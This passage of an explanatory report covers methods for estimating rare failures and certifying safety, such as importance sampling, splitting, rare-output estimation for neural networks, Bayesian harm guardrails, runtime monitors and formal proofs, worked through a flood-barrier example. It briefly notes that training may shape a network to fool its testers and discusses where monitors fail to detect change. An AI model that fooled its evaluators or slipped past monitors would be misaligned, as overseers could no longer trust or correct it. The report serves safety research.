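The barrier engineers have no record of a flood or a late closure, but they can gather other evidence by making their simulator produce floods quickly, testing the gates, searching old archives and questioning people who know the river. People often confuse how often the controller fails inside the world model with whether the world model is right, so the engineers need to keep the two separate.

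Simulating more cycles from model A would only help the engineers estimate A's flood probability more precisely, and no number of simulated cycles would show whether model B describes the real barrier better.

| Method | What people do | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Simulate dangerous conditions more often, then correct for it | Failure rate inside the model |
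| Splitting | Copy the simulated runs that are closest to failure | Failure rate inside the model |
| Altered cyclones | Adjust a real storm until the simulator makes it worse | Which failures the model allows |
| Low-probability estimation | Estimate how often a neural network gives a rare output | Failure rate for a chosen set of inputs |
| Learned driving simulators | Generate scenes that cars seldom meet | Which failures the model allows |
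| Trials and component tests | Create the dangerous conditions safely | Whether the model is right |
| Near misses | Study accidents that stopped partway | Whether the model is right |
| Historical and geological records | Look for extremes from before measurements began | Whether the model is right |
| Structured expert judgement | Ask experts for probabilities and test their accuracy | Whether the model is right, indirectly |

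### Importance sampling

A simulator that floods once in a billion cycles needs about a billion ordinary runs to produce one flood. With importance sampling, engineers simulate from a different distribution in which floods are common, and give each run a weight that corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the model's probability of conditions x, and q(x) their probability in the altered simulation. Then, as Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out,

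Pr_p(failure) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × I{x leads to failure}],

provided q gives some probability to every condition that can cause a failure under p.

In the extreme value example, surges exceed the threshold by an average of 1 unit, with an exponential tail, and a flood starts 15 units above the threshold. The exact chance that such a surge causes a flood is e⁻¹⁵, about 3 × 10⁻⁷. The engineers draw the excesses from an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 units instead of 1, so 37% of the simulated surges cause a flood. An excess of 16 units is about 200,000 times as likely in the altered simulation as in the original, so the engineers count it as 1/200,000 of a flood. After 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 14% of the true chance. Ordinary simulation would need about 160 million runs to match that precision.

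But if real surges have a heavier tail, with a shape parameter of 0.2, the true chance is about 10⁻³ and the estimate is too low by a factor of about 3,000. More runs would reduce the 14% but would not correct the factor of 3,000.

The method can also give a wrong answer about the model itself. If half the simulator's floods come from high surges and half from jammed gates, and the engineers make only the surges more common, their estimate will usually be about half what it should be. The standard error they calculate will probably not reveal that they missed the jammed gates. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* recommends drawing only a share α of the runs from the altered distribution and the rest from the original. No run can then have a weight above 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when α is one half. This stops one surprising run from dominating the estimate, though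 the ordinary runs may still miss very rare kinds of failure.

DNV, a Norwegian certification company, uses a statistical model to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, samples heavily near it, and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability. In simulations of a car's cruise control and of a drone, this method gave tighter limits than ordinary sampling. DNV points out that the limits hold only if the simulator and the assumed operating conditions are realistic enough.

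### Splitting

Splitting suits failures that develop in stages. The engineers start many simulated storms, end the runs in which the water stays low, and copy the runs in which it has risen furthest. Random variation then makes the copies diverge, and the engineers repeat the process at a higher level. If s measures how close a run is to failure, and L₁ to L_K are rising levels that end at failure, the probability is a product:

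Pr(s ≥ L_K) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If one run in ten passes at each of nine levels, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 runs per level, and if the levels behave independently, the standard error is about 28% of that estimate. Ordinary simulation would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy.

The difficulty is choosing s. Today's temperature, for example, is a poor guide to next week's heatwave, because the heatwave depends on weather patterns that form before the heat arrives. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, solved this with an AI emulator, a fast neural network that imitates a slower simulator. They trained it on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate model called PlaSim. They then started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July. They regularly used the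 emulator to forecast which runs were heading for extreme heat in early August, and copied those runs. The table compares several methods with a reference of 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs, for hot weeks in France and the American Midwest.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary PlaSim runs | Accurate up to return periods of about 50 years |
| Extreme value fit to 400 runs | Range includes the right answer, but is up to four times as wide as with emulator-guided splitting |
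| Splitting guided by current temperature | Heat levels off beyond about 100 years, which falsely suggests an upper limit |
| 50,000 runs of the emulator alone | Biased even for events that occur about once a decade |
| Splitting guided by the emulator | Accurate up to about 50,000 years |

The emulator simulated rare heat poorly but could still rank the runs. Its mistakes reduce the method's efficiency but don't bias the result, because PlaSim produces every run and the weights correct for the copying. For events with a return period of 10,000 years, the method was generally over 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, though the gain was only 10 to 25 times when measured by the accuracy of the probabilities for France.

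All these comparisons used PlaSim itself as the reference, and Lancelin and colleagues say they did not study how well its rare events match real ones. Splitting estimates the frequency of extreme heat in PlaSim a hundred times faster, but that frequency will be wrong for the real climate if PlaSim lacks a feedback that amplifies such heat.

### Altered cyclones

A simulator can also help people find extreme events that have never occurred. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in September 2022 and reached Nova Scotia. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the atmosphere two days earlier that would have sent it to the part of the American coast that Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012. They used a weather model that combines physical equations with learned corrections, and adjusted its starting state to minimise

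J = (h − g)² + α × (size of the initial change) + (a penalty for sudden jumps at the start).

Here h measures the air pressure at the target and g is a very low pressure. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, the simulated Fiona turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 in the unaltered forecast and 940 for the real Sandy. The search gave similar results for four other hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal also describe a search by Whittaker and Di Luca that made the June 2021 heatwave 3.7 °C hotter than the hottest of 75 ordinary simulations.

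Hakim and Agrawal stress that their results don't show how likely such a storm is. When they made 1,000 random changes of similar size, no simulated storm came close to that intensity. The intensity also depends on α, which the researcher chooses. Multiplying α by ten gave a storm of 950 hPa, and setting it to zero gave one of 896 hPa.

The simulator's faults also affect the altered storm. The model's grid points are roughly 300 km apart, too far to represent a hurricane's core. For most of the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was about 985 to 990 hPa, while the real storm's was about 930 to 935. Since the model was off by over 50 hPa for a real storm, its results for the altered one are very uncertain.

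The barrier engineers could alter a recorded storm until their controller fails in the simulator, then ask a meteorologist whether such a storm is possible. But this method can't find failures caused by jammed gates if the simulator doesn't model jamming.

### Rare outputs of neural networks

An AI system might do something disastrous on one input in a billion, too rarely for testers to find an example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is developing ways to estimate such probabilities.

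Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model, given random text, would predict a particular unlikely token (a piece of text) next. They first ran about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best. A method that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did worse, but beat ordinary sampling.

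Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activity of the same language models. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and splitting did so less often. Splitting also had less bias than the earlier extrapolation method, but its errors varied more between tokens. Parulekar and Liu say their method does not certify safety, partly because it can reach internal states that no real text would produce.

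*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies the rare outputs that a language model can give to one fixed prompt because its word selection is partly random. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the paper's form of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

The newest method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) runs no samples through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with inputs that follow a bell curve and use the approximate means, variances and higher-order statistics of the signals in each layer to calculate those in the next. With the computation needed for about 5,700 samples, ordinary sampling is useless for probabilities well below one in 5,700. With the same computation, the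 new method had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that. However, it works well only on untrained networks with random weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder.

All these methods need an assumption about the inputs. Wu and Hilton drew each token independently, Wu and colleagues drew inputs from bell curves, and Yang and colleagues fixed the prompt. Real requests to an AI system follow none of these patterns. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes learning the distribution of real inputs from samples. It argues that training may have shaped a network to fool people, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. This reasonably addresses worries about deception, but samples of past requests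 contain little information about rare requests and may contain none about new kinds.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that if inputs change after testing, an estimate may reveal very little about how the system will behave in practice. Suppose the inputs that trigger a disaster make up one in 10¹² of the test distribution but one in a million of real requests. Even a perfect estimate of the failure rate in testing would then understate the rate in real use by a factor of a million.

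### Learned simulators of rare driving scenes

Self-driving car companies use learned simulators to create scenes their cars rarely encounter. Waymo, for example, has shown its simulator generating a tornado and an elephant in the road. Such scenes can expose faults in the driving software, but they don't show how often those faults will matter, because the developers choose how often each scene appears in the simulation.

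To estimate a failure rate, a developer needs a simulator that accurately reproduces how often each scene occurs and how other road users react to the car. Realistic video is weak evidence that a simulator does either. Waymo's public Sim Agents Challenge tests the behaviour of simulated road users. Each simulator produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds of a recorded traffic scene, and the score depends on how well they match what actually happened. A manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in 32 versions, so the score can hardly show whether the simulator makes it ten times too rare. DNV's cruise-control test compared a simplified model with a more realistic simulator, which is useful but does not measure how much either differs from real driving.

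A harder test would leave one type of crash out of the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones, and then compare simulated crashes of that type with real ones.

### Trials in the dangerous conditions

Like the engineers who tested cold O-rings, the barrier's engineers could create the dangerous condition safely. They could close the gates late on calm days with strong tides, when a jam would not flood anyone.

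Such trials could test model D, in which one late closure in a thousand jams a gate, whereas early closures cannot. Engineers who start with 1% confidence in model D need to reduce it to 0.1% to meet the specification. About 2,300 late closures without a jam would do that. The trials would be much weaker evidence against a model in which one late closure in 10,000 jams a gate, or in which jams happen only in the currents of a severe storm.

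A scale model can reproduce some of those currents. At a scale of 1:25, engineers run the water at one-fifth of its real speed, because the speed of flows driven by gravity varies with the square root of their size. They can measure how the current pushes on the gate. Bearing friction doesn't follow the same rule, so they would have to test the bearings at full size.

### Near misses

A near miss is an accident that stopped partway. It provides real data on the early factors in the kind of product that splitting uses:

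Pr(flood) = Pr(gate sticks) × Pr(flood | gate sticks).

Suppose a gate stuck briefly in 20 of the 10,000 recorded cycles, or 0.2%, without causing a flood. The barrier then meets the specification only if fewer than one sticking gate in 2,000 leads to a flood. Twenty harmless cases show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 14% of sticking gates do. The shuttle's record had the same weakness, since it contained no failed secondary O-ring. Near misses can still reveal that a model is wrong. If model A had predicted one sticking gate in 10,000 cycles, the 20 recorded cases would be strong evidence against it before any flood occurred.

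People also have to act on near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9% power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues about the incident, but the warning never reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island. In March 1979, those operators made the same mistake with their reactor at nearly full power, and part of the core melted.

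### Historical and geological records

Old records can extend the data on natural extremes by centuries. Let F(h) be the probability that a year's highest water stays below a level h, and f the density of those yearly maxima. If people would have recorded every flood above h for m years, and they recorded k of them with heights z₁ to z_k, the likelihood is

F(h)^(m − k) × f(z₁) × … × f(z_k).

Years without a flood are therefore evidence too. In the earlier extreme value example, 100 exceedances were too few to distinguish a tail shape of 0 from one of 0.2. Over 300 years, the expected number of surges more than 10 units above the threshold is 0.1 for a shape of 0, but about 9 for a shape of 0.2. If harbour archives reliably showed that no such surge had occurred, this would favour a shape of 0 over one of 0.2 by more than 5,000 to 1.

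The flood that killed more than 130 people in Germany's Ahr valley in July 2021 shows what old records can add. Its peak flow was several times anything the gauge at Altenahr had measured since the 1940s, so it would have looked extraordinarily rare from those measurements alone. But floods had also devastated the valley in 1804 and 1910. A rough count can start in 1805, since starting with the 1804 flood would make floods look too common. It gives one disastrous flood in the 216 years through 2020, or two in 217 years if it includes 2021. That suggests a disastrous flood happens about once every 100 to 200 years on average. Floods as large as the one in 2021 are probably rarer, because the 1910 flood was smaller.

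Rainfall from a single modern station is less helpful. *Extreme Value Analysis based on Blockwise Top-Two Order Statistics* (2025) estimates a return period of 280 years for the 154 mm that fell in one day at a station in Cologne, about 50 km north of the valley. This was the highest daily total that month among some 2,000 German stations. With that many stations, about seven should exceed their own 280-year level in an average year.

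Even a fairly long series of measurements can give misleading estimates of rare events. *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression* (2022) describes river data from the Aare at Bern that begin in 1930. Estimates of the 100-year flood were fairly stable until 1999, but an analysis after that year would have given much higher values.

Geological evidence can go back further. *Effects of Mixed Distribution Statistical Flood Frequency Models on Dam Safety Assessments* (2021) combines yearly measurements at Pueblo, Colorado, with three floods from 1864 to 1894 and a paleoflood bound, a level that no flood seems to have exceeded over a long period. Geologists can infer such a bound from undisturbed ground. At the barrier, ground undisturbed for about 4,250 years would represent three million high tides without a surge of that height, as many as the engineers need. But the sea level and the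 shape of the coast may have changed over that time, and the ground would hold no evidence about late closures.

### Structured expert judgement

When no measurements exist, engineers can ask experts for probabilities. In a method developed by Roger Cooke, experts give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer. The organisers already know the answers to some of the questions and use these to test the experts. If an expert's ranges miss five of ten known answers, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose ranges were right 90% of the time would do that badly only about once in 600 tries. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow.

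Estimates of the space shuttle's risk show how much the choice of expert can matter, although nobody used Cooke's method to produce them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, so the engineers were roughly right and the managers' figure was more than 1,000 times too low.

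Test questions for experts, like cross-validation, work only where the answers are known. A hydrologist who gives reliable ranges for ordinary tides may be badly wrong about late closures. Experts may be more useful for pointing out what the model omits. If an expert mentions that a fast current could carry logs into the gate's guides, the engineers can test this by adding a log to the scale model.

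## Carrying doubt about the model into the safety guarantee

The barrier engineers will still have some doubt about their world model, however many bearings they test and archives they search. A verifier calculates the flood probability assuming the model is right, so the engineers have to account for that doubt separately.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for doing this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

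P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

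The barrier engineers' doubt about late closures has this form. If the verifier proves a flood probability of 10⁻⁹ per cycle, but there is a 1% chance that model D is right and one late closure in a thousand causes a flood, the total is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

ten times the limit. A stronger proof would not help, because reducing the 10⁻⁹ to zero would lower the total by only about one part in 10,000. The engineers have to reduce the doubt itself, or show that floods would be rarer than 10⁻³ even if their model is wrong. If the only serious alternative were model B, with its flood probability of 10⁻⁵, a 1% doubt would add just 10⁻⁷.

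*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano said in a talk that the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰. Almost any chance that the physics behind that number is wrong matters more than the number, unless a disaster would be nearly as improbable even then.

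It is hard to say how often such arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in a medical database. The study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws are probably more common than that, although a safety case may get more checking than an ordinary paper.

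They also divide the argument into a background theory T, a model M built from it, and a calculation C:

P(A) = P(T) P(M | T) P(C).

The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results. A machine-checked proof removes most calculation errors but does not show that the theory or the model is adequate. If the engineers give the theory a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model a 99% chance, and the calculation a 99% chance of being correct, their total doubt is 2.1%, which a perfect calculation would reduce to 1.1%.

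Doubt could just as well lower a risk estimate near 50% as raise it, but almost any alternative to a probability of 10⁻⁹ is higher. No argument is certain, so some doubt always remains, but Ord and colleagues argue that an independent second argument can shrink it. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the barrier's risk falls to about 10⁻⁷. But if a flaw in one gives the other a 10% chance of being flawed too, perhaps because both rely on the same friction formula, the risk is about 10⁻⁶, right at the limit.

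### An allowance for error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the allowance (1 − ε)ⁿ for a policy proved safe over n steps, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each step. The guarantee therefore weakens with each step, and if ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety over a million steps is only 0.37. A million steps take about 1,400 years if each step is a high tide, but 28 hours for a controller that makes ten decisions a second.

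"Wrong" can be made exact by defining ε as the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction for one step and the truth. Simulated and real outcomes can then be paired so that they differ with probability at most ε at each step. For models A and B the distance is about 10⁻⁵, which gives a safety guarantee of 90.5% over 10,000 cycles. That matches the chance of a flood-free record under B, so the allowance works well if the engineers know ε.

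ε is hard to estimate. If nothing in 10,000 cycles contradicted the model, the rule of three gives an upper limit on ε of 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 81% over the next year of high tides and 5% over the next 10,000 tides. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁶ floods per cycle, ε must be below 10⁻⁶, and showing that takes about as much data as measuring the flood probability directly. Some model errors also don't show up in the record, so even 3 × 10⁻⁴ may be too low.

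The formula is pessimistic in that it treats every error as a disaster. If only one error in a thousand caused a flood, the guarantee for a million steps would rise from 37% to 99.9%. But the engineers would need evidence that so few errors cause floods.

This formula also suits errors that arise independently each time better than errors that persist. A log has a separate chance of drifting into the guides at each closure, whereas a model that omits jamming is wrong about every late closure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model omits jamming. Then ε must be at least 1%, and over a thousand late closures the formula gives a guarantee of only 0.004%, even though the model has a 99% chance of being right about all of them. The formula from Ord and colleagues is much more informative for persistent errors.

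### Making the model less specific

The engineers can make the model less specific instead of estimating how likely it is to be wrong. "The gate closes in 5 to 20 minutes" is more likely to be true than "the gate closes in 9 minutes", so a proof based on the range is more likely to hold in reality.

| Method | What the verifier proves | What the engineers must still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism | The policy meets the specification for every behaviour in a set, whatever their probabilities | The real behaviour is in the set |
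| Sets of distributions | The policy meets it under every probability distribution in a set | The real distribution is in the set |
| Distributionally robust bounds | The policy meets it under every distribution within a chosen distance of the fitted one | The real distribution is that close |
| Conservative over-approximation | The policy meets it when each hazard is as bad as the engineers think possible | No real hazard is worse, and none is missing |

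Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism for modelling people, because a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may be impossible to build. At the barrier, the model could let ships' captains arrive at any time and any speed up to ten knots. The engineers need no data on how often each happens, and the proof covers even a captain who is trying to cause a flood. But if the model also lets captains stop in the gateway, no policy can close the gates safely and the verifier will reject them all. If the engineers leave that behaviour out because it is unlikely, the proof won't cover it.

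A set of distributions can represent both ordinary probability and uncertainty without probabilities, which economists call Knightian. ARIA wants its toolkit to handle both. The verifier uses the highest flood probability in the set, so the engineers don't have to choose weights for the distributions, as they would for model averaging. In the extreme value example, the 95% confidence interval for the tail's shape ran from −0.1 to 0.3. At the upper end, the flood probability is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is 34 times the limit. Changing when the gates close doesn't change the height of the surges, so no policy meets the limit. The engineers would have to raise the flood level from 15 units above the threshold to about 50, or collect enough data to narrow the interval. Even then, about one in 20 such intervals would not contain the true shape.

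A distributionally robust bound builds the set automatically by including every model within a chosen distance of the fitted one. If the distance is total variation and the engineers allow up to δ, the highest flood probability in the set is the fitted probability plus δ. To meet the specification, δ must be below 10⁻⁶, but the flood-free record alone supports no δ smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

Another common choice is relative entropy, the average log-score advantage that the true distribution has over the fitted one. If the fitted flood probability is p and the allowance is ρ nats per cycle, the worst case is the largest q for which

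q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ ρ.

For a p of 10⁻⁹, q stays below 10⁻⁶ only if ρ is below about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Over 10,000 cycles, an error of that size would lower the model's log-likelihood by an average of 0.06 nats relative to the true distribution, far too little to detect. The set also excludes any distribution that allows an event the fitted model rules out, because the distance to such a distribution is infinite. If the model assigns zero probability to a gate jamming, so does every distribution in the set.

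The engineers could instead let every surge be up to 5 units higher than the model predicts. With an exponential tail, this raises the flood probability from about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which still passes. The result therefore depends on the choice of distance, and the engineers need knowledge of the river to justify that choice.

Conservative over-approximation is common in engineering. In the earlier example, overcoming friction took 20% of the motor's thrust in an early closure and 80% in a late one. If the engineers add a 50% margin to the friction, a late closure needs 120% of the thrust and the verifier rejects it. If they add the same margin to each of five factors that multiply together, the load grows 7.6-fold. Even an early closure then needs 152% of the thrust, although every closure on record was early.

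A wider, less specific model reduces the doubt without eliminating it. Suppose it lowers the chance that the truth lies outside the model from 1% to 0.05%. If the probability of a flood is 10⁻³ when the truth lies outside, the doubt adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total flood probability. The policy can then meet the limit, but only if the verifier can prove that the flood probability within the wider model is below 5 × 10⁻⁷.

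### The most alarming plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use the data to decide which theories to include. They compare the problem to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging the experts' estimates of risk could hide a warning from the one who is right, but the highest estimate is never below the true risk. Because some experts are more credible than others, the method also considers each theory's posterior probability.

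In its simplest form, the method picks the theory τ̃ that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ).

If τ* is the true theory, then after enough data

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ P(harm | action, τ̃).

The theorem requires the data to be independent draws from one distribution. The theories must be distinct and countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), and the true one must be among them with a prior probability above zero. The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough but does not specify how much.

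In the barrier example, this method selects B whenever B's posterior probability is more than one ten-thousandth of A's. If B has a posterior of 0.1%, the averaged flood probability is only about 10⁻⁸, so the policy passes, but the harm bound is 10⁻⁵, so the guardrail rejects the policy. This extra caution is lost if B's posterior falls too low. When B described ordinary tides slightly worse than A, its posterior fell to about 10⁻⁴⁴, and this method would then choose A. That does not contradict the theorem, because a B with an error about tides is not exactly the true theory.

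A second version drops the requirement of independent data. It relies on the fact that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall very far. If y is the next observation and the data come from τ*, then

E[1/P(τ* | y)] = Σ_y p(y | τ*) × Σ_τ P(τ) p(y | τ) / [P(τ*) p(y | τ*)] ≤ 1/P(τ*).

The p(y | τ*) terms cancel, and the remaining numerator sums to at most 1. So 1/P(τ* | data) behaves like the wealth of a gambler whose bets never have a positive expected profit. Such a gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever turning $1 into $100. Similarly, the probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

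The guardrail then uses every theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all likelier ones. If α is below δP(τ*), the true theory stays in this set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If it does, then for each action, the highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is never below the true probability.

To choose α, the engineers need to know the true theory's prior probability. If it was 1% and they accept a δ of 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁴. But a 1% chance that the bound fails is large by the standards of the specification. Reducing δ to 10⁻⁶ requires an α below 10⁻⁸, so the guardrail would have to take into account theories with posteriors of about one in a hundred million. If the prior halves with every extra bit needed to describe a theory, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, and even a δ of 1% requires an α below about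 10⁻³².

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. Its payouts depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. The agent plays up to 25 rounds and learns from each payout. When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was near 1, the guardrail rarely stopped anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the agent did about as well as it did with a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes earning less with more explosions and sometimes earning more with fewer. The researchers list limiting excessive caution as an open problem.

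The system can also confuse harm with a sensor's record of it. One theory might predict when floods occur and another when the flood sensor records them. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works, but if the sensor fails, the data favour the second theory, which is the wrong one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories until the first failure. If the theory about actual floods also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the system can try to avoid ever tampering with it.

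### Monitors and backup controllers

A world model may be reliable only under certain conditions, so engineers can have a monitor check those conditions while the barrier operates. In an example about self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the world model's assumptions as the car drives and switch to a backup system when those assumptions fail. The backup has to meet a smaller set of core safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions. ARIA describes a similar design in which engineers certify the main controller, monitor and backup as one system.

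If each missed departure from the model's domain and each backup failure causes a flood, then

P(flood) ≤ P(flood within the domain) + P(leaving the domain) × [P(monitor misses it) + P(backup fails)].

Suppose conditions leave the domain once in a thousand cycles, the monitor misses 1% of these departures, and the backup fails 0.1% of the time. The second term alone is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the limit. For that term to fall below the limit, the two failure rates would have to total less than 0.1%.

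Stopping is also not always safe. A self-driving car can usually pull over, but a flood barrier that stops with its gates open lets the water in. If the monitor detects a gate slowing halfway through a late closure, the current may already be too strong for the backup to finish closing it. The monitor therefore has to use forecasts to raise the alarm while an early closure is still possible.

Monitors can detect only changes that affect their measurements. If the engineers measure the speed of the current, the monitor can respond to a current faster than any on record. It will not detect corrosion inside a bearing that still turns freely under a light load, or a sensor stuck at an ordinary value. Readings sometimes look steadiest just before a change, as the franc's exchange rate did before the Swiss National Bank abandoned its floor.

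A change in the frequency of rare events is especially hard to detect. If a new dredging policy raised the flood probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ per cycle but left ordinary water levels the same, the monitor would detect no change until a flood occurred, typically after about 100,000 cycles. The engineers could find out much sooner if someone told them about the dredging, so a list of changes that require a new safety review may be more useful here than another sensor.

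### The dispute over formal proofs

Critics of formal verification for AI safety argue that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough for a proof to give the same certainty about it. A spacecraft team can prove that its landing software has no bugs of certain kinds, but not that the craft will land. To prove that a new virus is harmless, scientists would need an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its starting state, yet in 2022 it was a notable achievement to simulate 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterial cell.

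The critics also doubt that a modest guarantee would help much against an adversary. If a DNA synthesiser refuses 99% of dangerous orders, an attacker can look for one of the remaining 1%. And even with a perfect proof, a buyer would have to check that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

Part of the disagreement is about what a guarantee means. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic bounds rather than requiring proof of zero risk. They also point to tasks with simple specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials or a synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. To prove that a synthesiser never prints a sequence from a fixed list, engineers need a model of the machine but not of the human body. This is much easier than proving that it never prints anything harmful, but it protects against less. Supporters add that engineers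 can design new systems to be easy to verify instead of trying to verify existing ones.

The critics are right that the hardware matters. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. They propose extending the proofs down to the hardware and including sensors that detect tampering, which would still leave assumptions about the sensors. ARIA lists as an open challenge how to show that a proof concerns the actual system.

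Another reply is that if AI systems can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs just one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong. An AI system's knowledge may also be hard to extract in a form people can audit. And the argument does not apply to accidents, since a gate can jam without anyone having predicted it.

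Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. A developer who relies on test results assumes that future inputs will resemble the tests, often without writing this down. Writing an assumption down lets other people challenge it. An engineer who reads "bearing friction does not depend on load" can check this by measuring the friction in a bearing under a heavy load.

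That is a good reason to write models down, but it doesn't make the assumptions true, and the most dangerous ones may still be unstated. A model that omits floating logs probably doesn't list their absence as an assumption. The reply therefore shows that formal verification is no worse than other methods in relying on assumptions, but not that anyone can justify a flood probability of 10⁻⁶.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

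ARIA's programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its original plan included £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning needed to build AI systems with safety guarantees. ARIA cancelled that part in 2025 and moved the money to its toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explains that AI had advanced faster than he expected and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive soon anyway.

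The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA says timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each team must state its assumptions and the kinds of attack it has considered, and a separate team then tries to break the software. If the proof is correct, a successful attack has to exploit a false assumption or a gap in the specification, so the attacks test the assumptions and specification, which the verifier cannot do. In an earlier American programme, verified software held up under sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter.

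Faster proofs make this outside scrutiny more important. ARIA expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so it is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. It also wants to apply the toolkit to physical systems and scientific models, including climate and epidemic models. It suggests that for some scientific models, the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to proving consistency.

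### LawZero's Scientist AI

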